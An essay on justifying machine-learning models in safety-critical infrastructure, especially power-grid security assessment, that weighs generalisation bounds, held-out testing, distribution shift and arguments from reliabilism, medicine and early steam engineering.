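# Justifying machine learning in safety-critical infrastructure without a theory of why it generalises

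## Machine learning in infrastructure and the missing explanation

Machine learning produces software from examples. Engineers gather cases for which they know the right answer, and an algorithm adjusts the numbers inside a general-purpose program, the model, until its outputs come close to those answers. Nobody writes down the rule that the finished model follows. Power grid operators, airlines, railways and weather services increasingly use these models to forecast, spot faults and, in a few places, control equipment.

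Much of this is critical infrastructure, which *SoK* (Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2026) defines as systems whose disruption would significantly affect public safety, economic stability, national security or essential services. Parts of it are also safety-critical, a term that the National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) uses for systems whose failure or malfunction can harm their users, the public or the environment. Its examples include power grid control, train braking and aircraft collision avoidance, while a utility's billing software would fall outside the definition.

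Engineers normally justify a safety-critical component by writing a specification, designing to it, and checking each stage of the work against it. A learned model's inner workings have no such specification, and the National Academies found that most established software safeguards do not carry over to machine learning. The model may pass every test its makers set, but no theory yet explains why it should keep working in conditions nobody foresaw. The person approving its deployment must decide how to proceed without that explanation.

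### Training, testing and the conditions of use

Most of these models are trained by supervised learning, in which each training example pairs an input with a known output, called the label. A neural network, the most common kind of large model, passes its input through layers of simple arithmetic units, and its output depends on millions or even billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. A loss function turns the network's errors on the training data into a single number, which the training algorithm reduces by adjusting the parameters in small steps. The loss rarely reaches zero, and the National Academies point out that even zero loss would guarantee nothing about how the network performs on new inputs.

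Engineers estimate generalisation, a model's performance on inputs it was not trained on, with a held-out test. The test uses data they have kept apart from training and from every design choice. The second condition is easy to break. If a team trains forty versions and keeps whichever scores best on the test data, those data have helped choose the model, and its score will overstate how well it generalises. Even when both conditions are met, the held-out inputs usually come from the same archive or simulator as the training inputs, so the test estimates performance only on inputs of that sort.

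To learn whether a power grid would stay stable after a sudden fault, engineers solve the equations of its generators in small time steps. In *Revisiting data-driven dynamic security assessment with a tabular foundation model*, Arowolo, Yang and Cremer (2026) score the outcome as (360 − d)/(360 + d), where d is the largest angle, in degrees, that opens between any two generators. A positive score means the grid is stable. On a large grid, the simulation involves thousands of variables and takes too long to run live. Researchers therefore run it in advance for many operating states, label each state stable or unstable, and train a classifier to predict the label from readings available before any fault, such as power injections and voltages. The classifier then answers almost at once. Random sampling rarely finds unstable states, so researchers use much of their computing time on ordinary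 states before they have enough unstable ones to train the classifier.

Distribution shift is a difference between the conditions that produced the training data and those the model meets in use. Sometimes only the inputs change, as when a heatwave pushes demand above anything in the data and the model has to extrapolate. The problem is worse when the correct answer for the same input changes. A classifier trained for one fault on one network layout depends on both, but neither is among its inputs. If the fault moves or a line is taken out for maintenance, identical readings may need the opposite classification. Arowolo and colleagues observe that the prediction error then has no bound, and that the new boundary between stable and unstable states cannot be found from the old data. They got good results on a new fault by giving the model its location and adding just ten simulated examples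 of it. This saves labour, but someone has to anticipate the fault.

A model can also cause the shift. Manoharan (2026), in *Audited Selective Verification for Risk-Controlled N-1 Thermal Contingency Screening under Deployment Shift*, notes that a learned controller steers the grid to operating points that earlier controllers would not have chosen, so safety estimates based on past data may no longer hold once it takes over. Manoharan tested such an estimate in simulation. A fast screen scored each possible line outage, and a threshold set on historical data determined which outages could skip a full check. At most 15% of the skipped outages were supposed to overload a line. As conditions drifted from the historical data, the share reached 50 to 86% on two of three test grids but stayed within the limit on the third.

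Operators try to limit the problem by stating an operating domain (called an "operational design domain" in aviation and road transport), the set of conditions in which the model should work. For a self-driving car, the domain might be dry motorways in daylight. For a grid model, it might be a range of demand and a list of network layouts. Stating the domain is easier than telling whether the training data cover it. The National Academies give two reasons for the difficulty: when each input consists of thousands of numbers, every input lies far from every other, and many projects train on data collected for another purpose. The models are also poor at detecting inputs that their training did not cover.

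### Where the models run now

ERCOT's *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025) is unusually specific about how machine learning is used. ERCOT, the Electric Reliability Council of Texas, manages about 90% of the state's electric load, for more than 27 million customers. In August 2025 it described two forecasting tools in use. One predicts how much charge the grid's batteries hold, and the other predicts the demand of large flexible loads, which are big customers that can vary their consumption. Both forecast the next two hours in five-minute steps, and the next day and week in hourly steps. The main forecast averages seven fairly conventional models. A neural network supplies an additional forecast for some extreme weather, where past examples are probably scarcest.

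A third tool, then still in development, looks for anomalies in market prices. Most of these come from bad input data, and under the existing hand-written rules some problems could go unnoticed for more than six months. ERCOT also said it might later use machine learning to speed up the calculation that finds the cheapest dispatch able to withstand equipment failures, because computing time currently limits how many cases it can study live. Another possible use was predicting which proposed power plants will actually be built, to help with long-term planning. Walton (2026), in *Machine Learning Curves*, reports that ERCOT is now working with MIT on machine learning for interconnection, the process of connecting new plants and loads to the grid.

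Forecasting was the first use elsewhere too. *A Pioneering Roadmap for ML-Driven Algorithmic Advancements in Electrical Networks* (2024) reports a survey in which 48% of respondents already used machine learning to forecast load and small-scale generation. Fewer than 10% used it for any other control-room task, including risk assessment (9%) and unplanned emergencies (5%). Wilden (2026), in *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand*, still names demand forecasting and maintenance priorities as the typical applications, and says uneven or unauditable outputs are holding back other uses.

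Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) describe a more advanced stage of adoption in *Load-Bearing*, which the Carnegie Endowment published on 3 December. They write that AI is becoming essential to managing the energy grid, keeping transport safe and protecting communications networks, that adoption is outrunning the safeguards, and that people will have fewer chances to step in as AI displaces staff. They compare this to the 1990s, when utilities began connecting their systems to the internet and took on security problems they are still fighting. The failure of an AI-enabled control system at a utility may cut off power, a more serious result than the needless fraud alert a customer may get when a bank's model fails. "Essential" seems too strong for what ERCOT described in 2025, since a grid can run on cruder forecasts at greater cost. The paper's account of where adoption is heading is harder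 to dispute, because some operators already use AI for more than forecasting.

### Advice and direct control

How much a wrong output matters depends heavily on how it is used. In December 2025 CISA and ASD's ACSC, the American and Australian cyber security agencies, and seven other national bodies issued *Principles for the secure integration of artificial intelligence in operational technology*. Operational technology is the equipment and software that runs physical processes. The guidance separates passive AI, which produces recommendations, from active AI, which directly influences control. It urges caution with active AI because a problem can escalate before staff notice it, and advises operators to limit active control that has no human in the loop.

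The Dutch-German grid operator TenneT has an advisory tool called GridOptions. According to *Advancing Power Grid Decision-Making* (Koster, 2025), it gives control-room staff context and recommendations for relieving congested lines, and the staff decide what to do. Machine-learning advice on how to reconfigure a network is still new, and NESO, Britain's system operator, found only a handful of transmission operators in the early stages of using it.

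Switzerland's grid operator, Swissgrid, has moved from automated recommendations to automated control. Generation and consumption must balance at every moment to hold the grid at 50 hertz, and when they diverge the operator buys "control energy" to close the gap. Swissgrid first built a tool that recommended which control energy to buy, but the control room hardly used it (Swissgrid, 2026). The company then turned the tool into an autopilot that decides what the grid needs and activates it automatically, and brought this into live operation between January and May 2025. Staff still check the results regularly, but only after the purchase, and Swissgrid says that the real-time task exceeds what people can analyse, which limits how much a person could catch beforehand. The autopilot selects among offers of energy, so its ordinary mistakes presumably cost money before they affect stability,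 whereas mistakes by a model that opened circuit breakers could affect stability immediately.

### An invented example

In this invented example, a transmission operator has trained a neural network to judge, every five minutes, whether its grid would survive the loss of any one line. Engineers call this property N-1 security, which is unrelated to cybersecurity. As Manoharan explains, a full calculation for every credible outage is too slow to repeat after each candidate action, and real operators already rely on faster approximations. The network in the example learned from simulated grid states that the full calculation had labelled secure or insecure, and it shows its own classification on a screen in the control room.

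At twelve verdicts an hour, the network produces 288 a day and 105,120 a year. If it classifies a secure state as insecure, staff either spend money rearranging generation unnecessarily or run the slow calculation and find no problem. The dangerous error is to classify an insecure state as secure, because then nobody acts. If a line then fails, its power moves onto neighbouring lines that cannot carry it, and those may fail too. Most of these dangerous errors would cause no harm, since harm also requires a line to fail while the state is insecure. The operator may therefore accumulate many of them without learning of any.

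Overall accuracy is a poor measure of safety here because it does not distinguish dangerous errors from other errors. A network that gives a verdict every five minutes and is right 99.9% of the time still makes about 105 errors a year, any number of which could be dangerous. If 1% of states are insecure, or about 1,051 a year, a program that always answered "secure" would be 99% accurate and would miss all of them. Errors are also likely to cluster. A grid that is insecure at 14:05 is probably still insecure at 14:10, so a network that misjudges the first state may make a dozen errors in an hour for the same reason.

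Only an "insecure" verdict from the network prompts somebody to look. The human in the loop therefore has no reason to intervene when the network wrongly reports "secure", which is the error that matters most, even though the network's advisory role puts it in the safer class on paper.

### Three questions about one network

People who say that nobody understands such a network may have any of three complaints in mind, and the remedies differ.

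Staff may want to know why the network gave a particular output, such as "insecure" at 14:05. One tool for this, SHAP, divides the credit for a prediction among the inputs, and might show that the output was mostly due to the flow on one heavily loaded line. ERCOT attributes the slow adoption of machine learning partly to poor explainability and expects such tools to change how far people trust it. CISA and ASD's ACSC are less sure, and call it an open question whether the tools are adequate for operational technology. Explanations of single outputs help with audits and with tracing faults, but staff cannot infer from them what the network will do with the next input.

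A deeper puzzle is why the method generalises at all. A network with millions of parameters could fit its training examples in many ways, most of which would fail on new inputs, yet training tends to find one that works. Learning theory offers generalisation bounds, which are proved upper limits on how much worse a model does on new inputs than on its training data, but the National Academies note that these guarantees rest on assumptions that do not hold in practice.

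The operator most needs to know whether the network will hold in conditions nobody foresaw, and neither of the other answers would settle that. A theory that fully explained success on new inputs from the same simulator might still not apply to a fault missing from the simulator. A transparent method has the same problem. The fast screen in Manoharan's study was a linear formula that any power engineer can derive and inspect. On the largest test grid, under stress, it predicted no line overload for 97% of a set of outages that all caused one.

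Tests under deliberately varied conditions can provide evidence that a model generalises without a theory of why it does, but only for the range of conditions tested. *Protection-Oriented Assessment of Machine Learning-Based Fault Detection in Power Systems* (2026) examines learned detectors that decide when to disconnect a faulted line. One detector tripped falsely in 0.006% of time windows well before a fault and in 0.138% of windows just after a fault had cleared, about 23 times as often, when losing another line is most dangerous to the grid. The test data covered eight network layouts, and the paper limits its result to the configurations in that data, so any other layout would need its own test.

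## What learning theory can promise about a trained network

Suppose the transmission operator in the invented example trained its network on a million simulated grid states, and the network misclassifies almost none of them. The operator wants to know how often the network will be wrong on states it has not seen. One approach is to try to prove that the training result carries over to new states, taking some account of the network itself. The other is to test the network on new states without considering how it works. For most networks, only testing gives a useful number, as a little arithmetic shows.

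### The classical bound

A network that makes no errors on its training data may have memorised them. Around 1970 Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis worked out how far memorisation could push a model's training error below its error on new data, using a measure of how flexible a family of models is. A family "shatters" a set of inputs if, for every possible way of labelling them "secure" or "insecure", some setting of the model's parameters reproduces the labels. The VC dimension, named after the two mathematicians, is the size of the largest set that the family can shatter. Straight lines on a plane can shatter a set of three points but no set of four, so their VC dimension is three.

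Burges (1998), in *A Tutorial on Support Vector Machines for Pattern Recognition*, gives the resulting generalisation bound. With probability at least 1 − δ,

error on new inputs ≤ error on training data + √( [h(ln(2n/h) + 1) + ln(4/δ)] / n )

Here n is the number of training examples, h is the VC dimension of the family, and δ, usually set to 0.05, is the chance that an unlucky draw of training data breaks the bound. The bound assumes that the training examples and the future ones come independently from the same probability distribution. It holds for any such distribution, which Burges calls remarkable.

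Now let h and n both be one million. The first part of the sum, divided by n, is ln 2 + 1, or 1.693. The part with δ adds about four millionths. The square root is 1.30, so the error rate on new inputs is at most 130 percentage points above the error rate in training. No error rate can exceed 100%, so the bound is vacuous, meaning that it rules nothing out.

Even a network that is small by today's standards can have a VC dimension of a million. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, construct a two-layer network with 2n + d parameters that can reproduce any labelling of n examples with d input numbers each. A little over two million parameters are therefore enough to shatter a million points. More data would help only slowly, and with h still at one million, the square root falls to one percentage point only at about 135 billion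 examples. The bound can be weak even for tiny models. *Improved Vapnik Cervonenkis bounds* considers a case with a VC dimension of 10, a thousand examples and a training error of 20%. One of Vapnik's own versions of the bound comes out above 61% there, worse than guessing, and the paper lowers it to about 43%.

A vacuous bound is not evidence that a model is bad. Burges gives the example of a classifier that copies the label of the nearest training example. Its VC dimension is infinite, so the bound is vacuous, but the classifier often works well.

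### The held-out bound

For a held-out test, Langford (2005), in *Tutorial on Practical Prediction Theory for Classification*, gives a much simpler formula. With probability at least 1 − δ, the true error rate lies within

√( ln(2/δ) / (2n) )

of the rate observed on n test cases. With 10,000 cases and δ = 0.05, that is plus or minus 1.4 percentage points. Neither the VC dimension nor the number of parameters appears in it.

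The proof treats each test case as the toss of a biased coin, where the bias is the network's unknown error rate. The probability of getting a given number of errors in 10,000 tosses depends only on that bias, and the number is rarely far from 10,000 times the error rate. The same reasoning would apply to a human expert or to guesses made by rolling dice. The proof works because the network was already fixed when the test cases arrived.

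Training data do not have this property, because the algorithm chose the network for doing well on them. A bound based on training error must therefore hold at once for every network that training might have chosen, a requirement called uniform convergence. If the team tests forty versions on the same 10,000 cases and keeps the best, ln(2/δ) becomes ln(80/δ) and the margin grows only from 1.4 to 1.9 points. But a network with a million parameters of 32 bits each has 2 to the power of 32 million possible settings. Replacing forty with that number gives a margin of 333 percentage points, even with a million examples. The VC dimension replaces this crude count with a more refined measure, but the margin for large networks is still too wide.

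Langford notes that the only assumption nobody can verify is that the cases are independent draws from one distribution. Independence is a reasonable approximation for well-separated days in his example of rain forecasting, but a poor one for consecutive grid states. At one verdict every five minutes, 10,000 verdicts take 35 days. If the twelve verdicts in each hour tend to be right or wrong together, the test is equivalent to perhaps 833 independent cases, and the margin widens to 4.7 points. A 35-day test in spring would also miss the grid states that occur in August heat.

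The operator could draw its test states at random from the simulator, which guarantees that they are independent, but the result then holds only for the simulator's mix of states.

The margin also depends on which rate the operator measures. If 1% of states are insecure, 10,000 random cases include about 100 of them, so the operator knows the share of insecure states that the network misses only to within 14 percentage points. *Learning Theory*, a set of lecture notes, rearranges the formula to give the number of cases needed. A margin of ε takes ln(2/δ)/(2ε²) cases, so a margin of a tenth of a percentage point takes 1.8 million, and even that margin is far too wide for failures that must be rarer than one in a million.

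### Random labels

In about 2016, Zhang and colleagues showed that standard image classifiers can fit random labels. Until then, one could hope that the classical bounds were merely loose and that large networks were in some sense less flexible than their parameter counts suggested. The researchers replaced every training label in CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories, with a random one. Inception, a network with about 1.6 million parameters, still reached 100% accuracy on the training images, but its 9.78% on the test images was no better than chance. Trained on the true labels, the same network also reached 100% in training and scored 85.75% on the test.

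The networks also fitted images of pure noise. On ImageNet, which has over a million photographs in a thousand categories, a network learned 95.2% of the random labels. Training on random labels took a small multiple of the usual time, and the team did not retune any settings.

Only the labels had changed, so any argument for good generalisation that rests on the architecture, the number of parameters or the training algorithm applies equally to the network trained on nonsense labels. That network's gap between training and test accuracy was 90 points, so any such argument must allow for a gap that large. This rules out VC dimension and several related measures as explanations of good generalisation.

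The other standard explanation was regularisation, meaning techniques that discourage complicated solutions, for instance by penalising large parameters. Turning on two such techniques raised Inception's test accuracy from 85.75% to 89.05%, a useful gain, but most of the generalisation was there without them. Some evidence does support the explanation, since an older network, AlexNet, failed to fit random labels when large parameters were penalised.

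Theorists responded by restricting the family to networks resembling those that training tends to find, such as ones whose parameters stay close to their starting values. Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, tested bounds of this kind on five-layer networks trained to read handwritten digits. As the number of training examples, n, increased, the test error fell roughly as n to the power −0.43, while the bounds grew at least as fast as n to the power 0.68. Ten times as much data therefore cut the errors by a factor of about 2.7 and made the bounds at least 4.8 times as large. The effect depended on the training settings, and the bounds behaved better when training processed more examples per step.

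Nagarajan and Kolter also proved a stronger result for a few constructed cases. Even when a uniform convergence bound covers only the networks that training produces, all of which err on at most 1% of new inputs, it still allows a gap of at least 99 percentage points between training error and error on new inputs. These networks have mostly simple boundaries between classes, with microscopic irregularities that hardly affect error on new inputs but must be included in a worst-case bound. The result does not rule out uniform convergence working in other cases, for example with explicit regularisation.

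### Bounds that rule something out

PAC-Bayes bounds do not treat all networks alike. Before seeing the data, the analyst spreads probability over the possible networks. After training, the analyst describes the outcome as a second distribution, a cloud of networks around the trained one. In a common form, the bound on the gap is

√( [KL + ln(2√n/δ)] / (2n) )

where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the cloud has moved from the original distribution. With a million examples, a KL of 20,000 gives a gap of ten percentage points, however many parameters the network has. A broad cloud costs less than a narrow one, so networks that still work when someone jiggles their parameters get better bounds.

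Zhang and Louis (2025), in *Position*, credit Gintare Karolina Dziugaite and Daniel Roy with making this practical in 2017. They searched for a cloud that made the bound small, and obtained non-vacuous bounds for neural networks. Their guarantee covers a network picked at random from the cloud. Other teams compressed the trained network, since a network with a short description belongs to a small family. By the counting argument above, a network that fits into 3.6 kilobytes under a scheme fixed in advance has a gap of at most ten percentage points on a million examples. By 2024 Sanae Lotfi and colleagues had extended compression bounds to the language models GPT-2 and LLaMA2. Than and Phan (2025), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks without any modification*, object that all these methods certify an altered model, and that nothing ties the original's behaviour to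 it. The guarantee would therefore not cover the network an operator runs.

Than and Phan bound the error of the unaltered network. They divide the input space into regions, count the training examples in each, and compute the bound from those counts and the training error. The bound was non-vacuous for all 30 ImageNet networks they tried, the largest of which had 600 million parameters. For one large network with a measured error of 20%, the bound was 30%. It tightens slowly with more data, and halving the gap takes about sixteen times as many examples.

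Göring, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Escaping Parameter Space*, got closer with a method based on what the network computes rather than on its parameters. They split the training data into five parts and train a version of the network without each part. They then label each omitted example by a vote among its nearest neighbours in the network's last-layer representation. They add up how often the vote is wrong, how often it disagrees with the version trained without those examples, and how often that version disagrees with the fully trained network, each with a statistical margin. The total is an upper bound on the error rate of the fully trained network, which is the one that goes into use. For a ResNet-50 network, the bound was 12.4% on CIFAR-10 and 44.6% on CIFAR-100, which has a hundred categories.

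These numbers are less impressive to an operator than to a theorist. On CIFAR-10, the closest bound was 8.0 points above the measured test error, while a held-out test on the dataset's 10,000 test images has a margin of 1.4 points. Göring and colleagues also rely on held-out data in their proof, so the best recent bounds seem to have improved partly by becoming more like a held-out test. This matters in practice because EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, asks applicants for generalisation bounds.

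### Whether a theory exists or is coming

A tight bound could still be a poor explanation. Zhang and Louis argue that if a measure captures why networks generalise, it should stay roughly constant when someone changes a training detail that barely affects the test error. They trained a ResNet-50 on pictures of clothing and tracked its path norm, a measure of parameter size that many regard as the best of its kind. With one standard training algorithm, the path norm started near 100,000 and fell steadily as the amount of training data grew. With a second algorithm, it was near 0.1 and moved up and down, but reducing that algorithm's step size by a factor of ten raised it above 100,000. Neither the change of algorithm nor the change of step size had much effect on the test error.

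A leading PAC-Bayes measure was steadier, but it gave nearly the same values for handwritten digits, clothing and CIFAR-10 photographs, which differ greatly in difficulty. Another PAC-Bayes bound did track difficulty, but it is computed from the architecture and data, not the training procedure, so it can't show how training affects the result. I would be wary of any safety argument that ranked two candidate networks by such a measure without repeating these tests.

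Andrew Gordon Wilson's *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025) argues that the supposed puzzles of how deep networks generalise also occur in simple models, and that existing tools such as PAC-Bayes account for them. One such puzzle is double descent, which also occurs in linear regression: as a model grows, its test error falls, rises near the point where it has as many parameters as training examples, and then falls again. In Wilson's view, a flexible family of models is harmless as long as training favours its simpler members whenever they fit the data.

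*Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) concludes from the random-label experiment that the family of networks is not simple, even counting only those that training effectively reaches. If simplicity explains the networks' success, it must come from training's choice of network for a given set of labels.

Madhow and Wang (2026), in *Deep lifts*, prove that such a preference can arise without help from the training algorithm. They consider picking a network at random from all those that fit the data. If a small network could also have fitted the data, a large one can reproduce it in an enormous number of ways, and these copies outnumber the networks that fit the data but generalise badly. The error then shrinks roughly as wdWD/n, where n is the number of training examples, W and D are the width and depth of the large network, and w and d are those of the small one. Suppose the large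 network is 1,000 units wide and 10 layers deep, and the small one is 10 wide and 3 deep. Ignoring constants and logarithms, wdWD is 300,000, compared with 100 million for a count based on the large network alone. Training a network this way is infeasible, so the theorem explains a tendency but does not certify any actual product.

Wilson is probably right that large networks do not break any law of statistics. But an operator needs to know which network will fail and where, and a general preference for simplicity is not enough to determine that. Zhang and Louis also tested a compression bound proposed in 2022 to explain generalisation, and found that both of its components failed.

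Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, concede that current understanding "remains primitive" but expect a theory resembling physics, which they call learning mechanics. They point to simplified networks that can be solved exactly, and to simple empirical laws such as those relating test performance to the amount of data and computation. They prefer accurate predictions of average behaviour to rigorous worst-case bounds. Ariosto (2024), in *Statistical Physics of Deep Neural Networks*, explains that such bounds are of little practical use because they must allow for many pathological cases that hardly ever arise.

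The preference makes sense for science but is awkward for safety. A mature learning mechanics might predict that a network trained on ten million grid states will misclassify 0.2% of new ones, which would help an operator decide how much data to buy. But that prediction alone would not bound the errors of a particular network on a rare kind of state. Simon and colleagues list safety among their aims, mainly because regulators struggle to govern a technology that nobody can describe clearly.

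### When the conditions change

The bounds above all assume that future inputs come from the same distribution as the data. Shai Ben-David and colleagues proved the best-known bound without that assumption, and *Domain Adversarial Neural Networks for Domain Generalization* (2021) sets it out. In slightly simplified notation,

error in new conditions ≤ error in old conditions + D + λ

Two networks from the family may disagree with each other at different rates on old and new inputs, and D is the largest difference between those two rates for any pair. λ is the lowest sum of error rates on old and new conditions that any single network in the family can achieve.

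The proof compares the network in use, N, with the best joint network, B. In the new conditions, N can be wrong only where B is wrong or where N and B disagree. They disagree at most D more often there than in the old conditions, where they can disagree only if at least one of them is wrong. N's error in the new conditions is therefore at most its old error, plus D, plus λ, which is the sum of B's errors in both conditions.

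A held-out test measures the old error. Estimating D requires inputs from the new conditions but not their correct answers, so the operator can start once the new readings arrive. *KL Guided Domain Adaptation* (2021) points out that this is still hard because it requires searching for the worst pair of networks. D may also be useless for a very flexible family of networks. If a heatwave produces inputs unlike any in the data, some pair in the family will agree on all the old inputs and disagree on all the new ones, which makes D equal to 1 and the bound vacuous again.

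λ needs correct answers from the new conditions. *A New PAC-Bayesian Perspective on Domain Adaptation* (2015) calls it "non-estimable" without them, and theorists commonly assume that it is small. On a power grid it need not be. Suppose a maintenance outage reverses the correct answer for 8% of the states without changing the readings. D is then zero. But any network must now be wrong about those states either before the outage or during it, so λ is at least 8%. A network with an old error of 0.5% will now be wrong about 8% of the time, and a check on its inputs would show nothing unusual.

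Theorists have tried to remove λ. *On f-Divergence Principled Domain Adaptation* (2024) shows how to replace it with a term that compares the correct answers in the old conditions with those in the new, but the operator doesn't have the correct answers for the new conditions either. *Domain Adaptation with Asymmetrically-Relaxed Distribution Alignment* (2019) derives a bound that can guarantee correct answers for some inputs of a kind absent from the training data. The bound assumes that the classes stay separate and connected in a particular way as conditions change, and nobody can observe whether they do.

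Göring and colleagues report that their certificates extend to distribution shift, but their experiment did not test whether an existing certificate still holds after a shift. They classified images by nearest-neighbour vote, using an existing network's representation of them. On ImageNet, the measured error was 20.9% and the certified limit was 23.1%. On ImageNet-V2, a later collection meant to resemble the original, the figures were 37.5% and 43.0%. For the second result, they rebuilt the classifier from labelled ImageNet-V2 images and tested it on others, so this was a new certificate that required data from the new distribution. They attribute its wider margin to the harder setting, but most of the widening comes from the smaller test set. A fifth of ImageNet-V2's 10,000 images is 2,000, and with that many test cases their formula gives exactly the reported margin of 5.5 points. At ImageNet's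 lower error rate, it would still give about 4.8 points.

Grid operators can estimate λ before any outage or heatwave they foresee by simulating the event and using the full calculation to get the correct answers.

### The part that theory could close

Better theory could help predict how well a network will perform on new inputs of the same kind as its training data. A held-out test already provides most of that information, so theory would help most where labelled cases are scarce, as with recordings of real grid disturbances. A theory that predicted where in the operating domain errors concentrate would be more useful than a tighter bound on the average error, because the operator could then test there.

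A theorem that uses only the data and the network cannot guarantee that the network will be right in conditions the data don't cover. Two grids could behave identically in every condition the data cover and oppositely in one condition outside them. Training would produce the same network for both, and in that condition it would be wrong about one of them. No such theorem can determine which grid the operator has. Faster theorem-proving, by people or machines, would not change this, because the missing information is a fact about the grid.

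Engineers do know such facts. The equations that govern power flow hold in a heatwave as well as in spring. If a theory could establish that a network had learned those equations, rather than a shortcut that matches them on the training data, engineers could trust the network about as far as they trust the equations. None of the bounds above establishes this. They limit how often a network is wrong under stated assumptions, and a shortcut that works on every familiar state would satisfy them as well as the equations would.

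## Arguments for using a method that works but is not explained

In the invented example, nobody at the transmission operator can derive the network's outputs from the physics of the grid, and learning theory does not guarantee them either. The operator might still be justified in using the network, since people rely on many things they cannot explain. Supporters of unexplained models have based several arguments on this fact, and each requires the operator to produce different evidence.

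### A reliable record

The most general argument comes from philosophy. Reliabilism is the view that a belief is justified if the process behind it usually produces true beliefs, whether or not the believer can say how the process works. Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for trust*, applied it to computer simulations, which involve too many steps for anyone to follow, and called the result computational reliabilism. Durán (2025), in *Beyond transparency*, extended it to machine learning. For the grid operator, the argument would go like this:

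- A belief is justified if it comes from a process that tends to give true results.
- The network is such a process.
- Therefore staff are justified in believing its verdicts, even though nobody can trace how it reached them.

The second premise is the problem, because a process's record depends on the conditions in which it was used. Durán and Formanek claim only that a process that is reliable in one situation will very likely be reliable in a similar one, all else being equal. In a heatwave, the operator doesn't know whether conditions are similar to those in the record.

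Durán accepts that an algorithm may be reliable only locally. His example is Watson for Oncology, an IBM system that recommended cancer treatments. It had a good reputation in the United States, but in South Korea and Denmark only a fraction of its recommendations came close to what local doctors thought best. The disagreement does not prove the system wrong, and according to some reports IBM had exaggerated its abilities. Still, a Korean hospital could not rely on the system's American record alone.

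Durán also treats reliability as a propensity rather than merely a track record, so it covers what the process would do in cases that have not come up yet. Signs of it include past successes, sound technical practice, a connection to accepted scientific knowledge, and scrutiny by other experts. To show why the connection to scientific knowledge matters, he discusses a network that Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang trained in 2016 on about 1,850 identity photographs to tell criminals from other people. It scored 0.954 on a measure for which guessing gives 0.5 and perfection gives 1. When they retrained it on random labels, its accuracy fell to 48%, so it had found some real pattern in the photographs. Durán argues that the pattern still gives nobody a reason to believe that a person is a criminal, because criminality depends on laws and social conditions, and facial features alone cannot establish it.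 The case for trusting the grid network is much stronger, since known equations connect its inputs to the right answer.

A trained network is harder to show reliable than an ordinary simulation. Durán and Formanek list several sources of reliability, and they rank verification and validation above expert judgement. Verification checks that a program correctly solves the equations of its model, and validation compares the results with the world. A trained network has no equations of its own to verify. Another source is robustness analysis, in which researchers check whether several quite different models agree. Their example compares two epidemic models, one that follows individual Italians and one that follows whole populations. Ten networks trained on the same grid simulator would all inherit the simulator's mistakes, so their agreement would add little evidence of reliability.

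Durán does not say how to weigh the signs of reliability when they conflict, so the operator learns what kinds of evidence to collect but not how much is enough.

### Medicines of unknown mechanism

Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it relieved pain, and psychiatrists have long used lithium without knowing why it steadies mood. Some argue that careful tests can justify using an unexplained model, just as careful trials can justify giving people an unexplained drug.

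Its supporters add that a good test is worth more than a good explanation in fields like medicine, where plausible theories have often been wrong. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they thought removing more tissue would stop breast cancer returning, until trials showed otherwise. Many people expected large doses of vitamins to prevent cancer, but researchers stopped one trial of beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A early because the people taking them, who were already at high risk of lung cancer, developed more of it and died more often. Roughly nine in ten drugs that enter development never win approval.

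A drug trial can show that a drug works without explaining how, because patients are assigned to groups at random. Any other differences between the groups, including in causes nobody has thought of, are due to chance. A held-out test of a machine learning model has no randomised comparison. However, a doctor never learns how the same patient would have fared without the drug, whereas a grid operator can run the full calculation afterwards and check whether the model's verdict was right. Measuring the model's accuracy therefore doesn't require randomisation.

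Finding out whether the network makes the grid safer is harder, because that depends on what staff do with its outputs. The operator could test this by using the network only in randomly chosen weeks. Blackouts are too rare to serve as the outcome, so the operator would have to measure something more common, such as the hours the grid spends in an insecure state.

Drug regulators also approve a drug for stated uses and keep collecting reports of side effects afterwards, because a trial can miss rare harms. If a drug seriously harms one person in 10,000, a trial in which 3,000 people take it has a 74% chance of including no such case. The operator would likewise need to keep checking its method in use. It could not wait for complaints, because a wrong "secure" verdict usually has no visible effect, so it would have to routinely recalculate a sample of those verdicts.

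The analogy with medicine is weakest on the scale of a single failure. A drug's side effects usually appear in one patient at a time, and doctors can stop prescribing it after the first few cases. A neural network used to run a power grid affects everyone connected to the grid, and other operators may have bought the same network, so its first visible failure could be a large blackout.

### Boilers before thermodynamics

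Simon and colleagues point out that steam engines came before thermodynamics and that aircraft built by trial and error helped motivate aerodynamic theory. They offer this history as a reason to look for a theory of deep learning. People may also use it to argue that society need not wait for such a theory, because engineers built useful machines before they understood them, learned from the failures, and can do so again.

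American steamboats show how deadly that kind of learning could be. James Watt had opposed high-pressure steam as too likely to explode, but after his patent expired in 1800 other engineers built high-pressure engines. Nancy Leveson, a software safety researcher, tells the story in a 1992 essay, reprinted in IEEE PSES's *Product Safety Engineering Newsletter* (2021). Engineers soon knew a good deal about engines but little about boilers. They fitted safety valves, and lead plugs meant to melt if the boiler overheated, yet explosions kept increasing. Leveson blames the designers' ignorance of what happened inside a boiler, and owners and crews who overrode the devices to get more work done. The US Commissioner of Patents estimated that 233 steamboat explosions killed 2,562 people between 1816 and 1848. *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux* (Langlois, Denault and Kimenyi, 1994) cites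 a historian's higher estimate of about 3,270.

In Leveson's account, Congress corrected the problem with a strict law in 1852. Langlois and colleagues' figures for the western rivers complicate this. Boiler explosions killed 0.60 people per million person-miles in 1825 and 0.12 in 1852, and most of that improvement came before the law could have had any effect. But travel grew about fortyfold over the same period, so annual deaths rose from 30 to 238. A model that spreads from one control room to fifty could likewise become safer per verdict while doing more harm in total. The law did seem to help at first, as deaths fell to 10 in 1853, but 114 people died the year after.

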